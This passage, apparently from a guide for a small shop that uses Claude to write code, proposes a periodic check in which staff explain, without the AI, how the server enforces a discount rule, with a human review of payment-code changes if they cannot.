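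A team can manage without anyone understanding the whole system, as long as someone understands each important part well enough to notice a wrong answer. The shop can test this every few months. The owner picks a rule, such as the one against double discounts, and asks the developer and the colleague separately where the server enforces it, what would break if it failed and how to turn discounts off. They answer without Claude, then check the code. If neither can answer these questions about the payment code, a person should read the next few changes to it, even if every other measure looks good.
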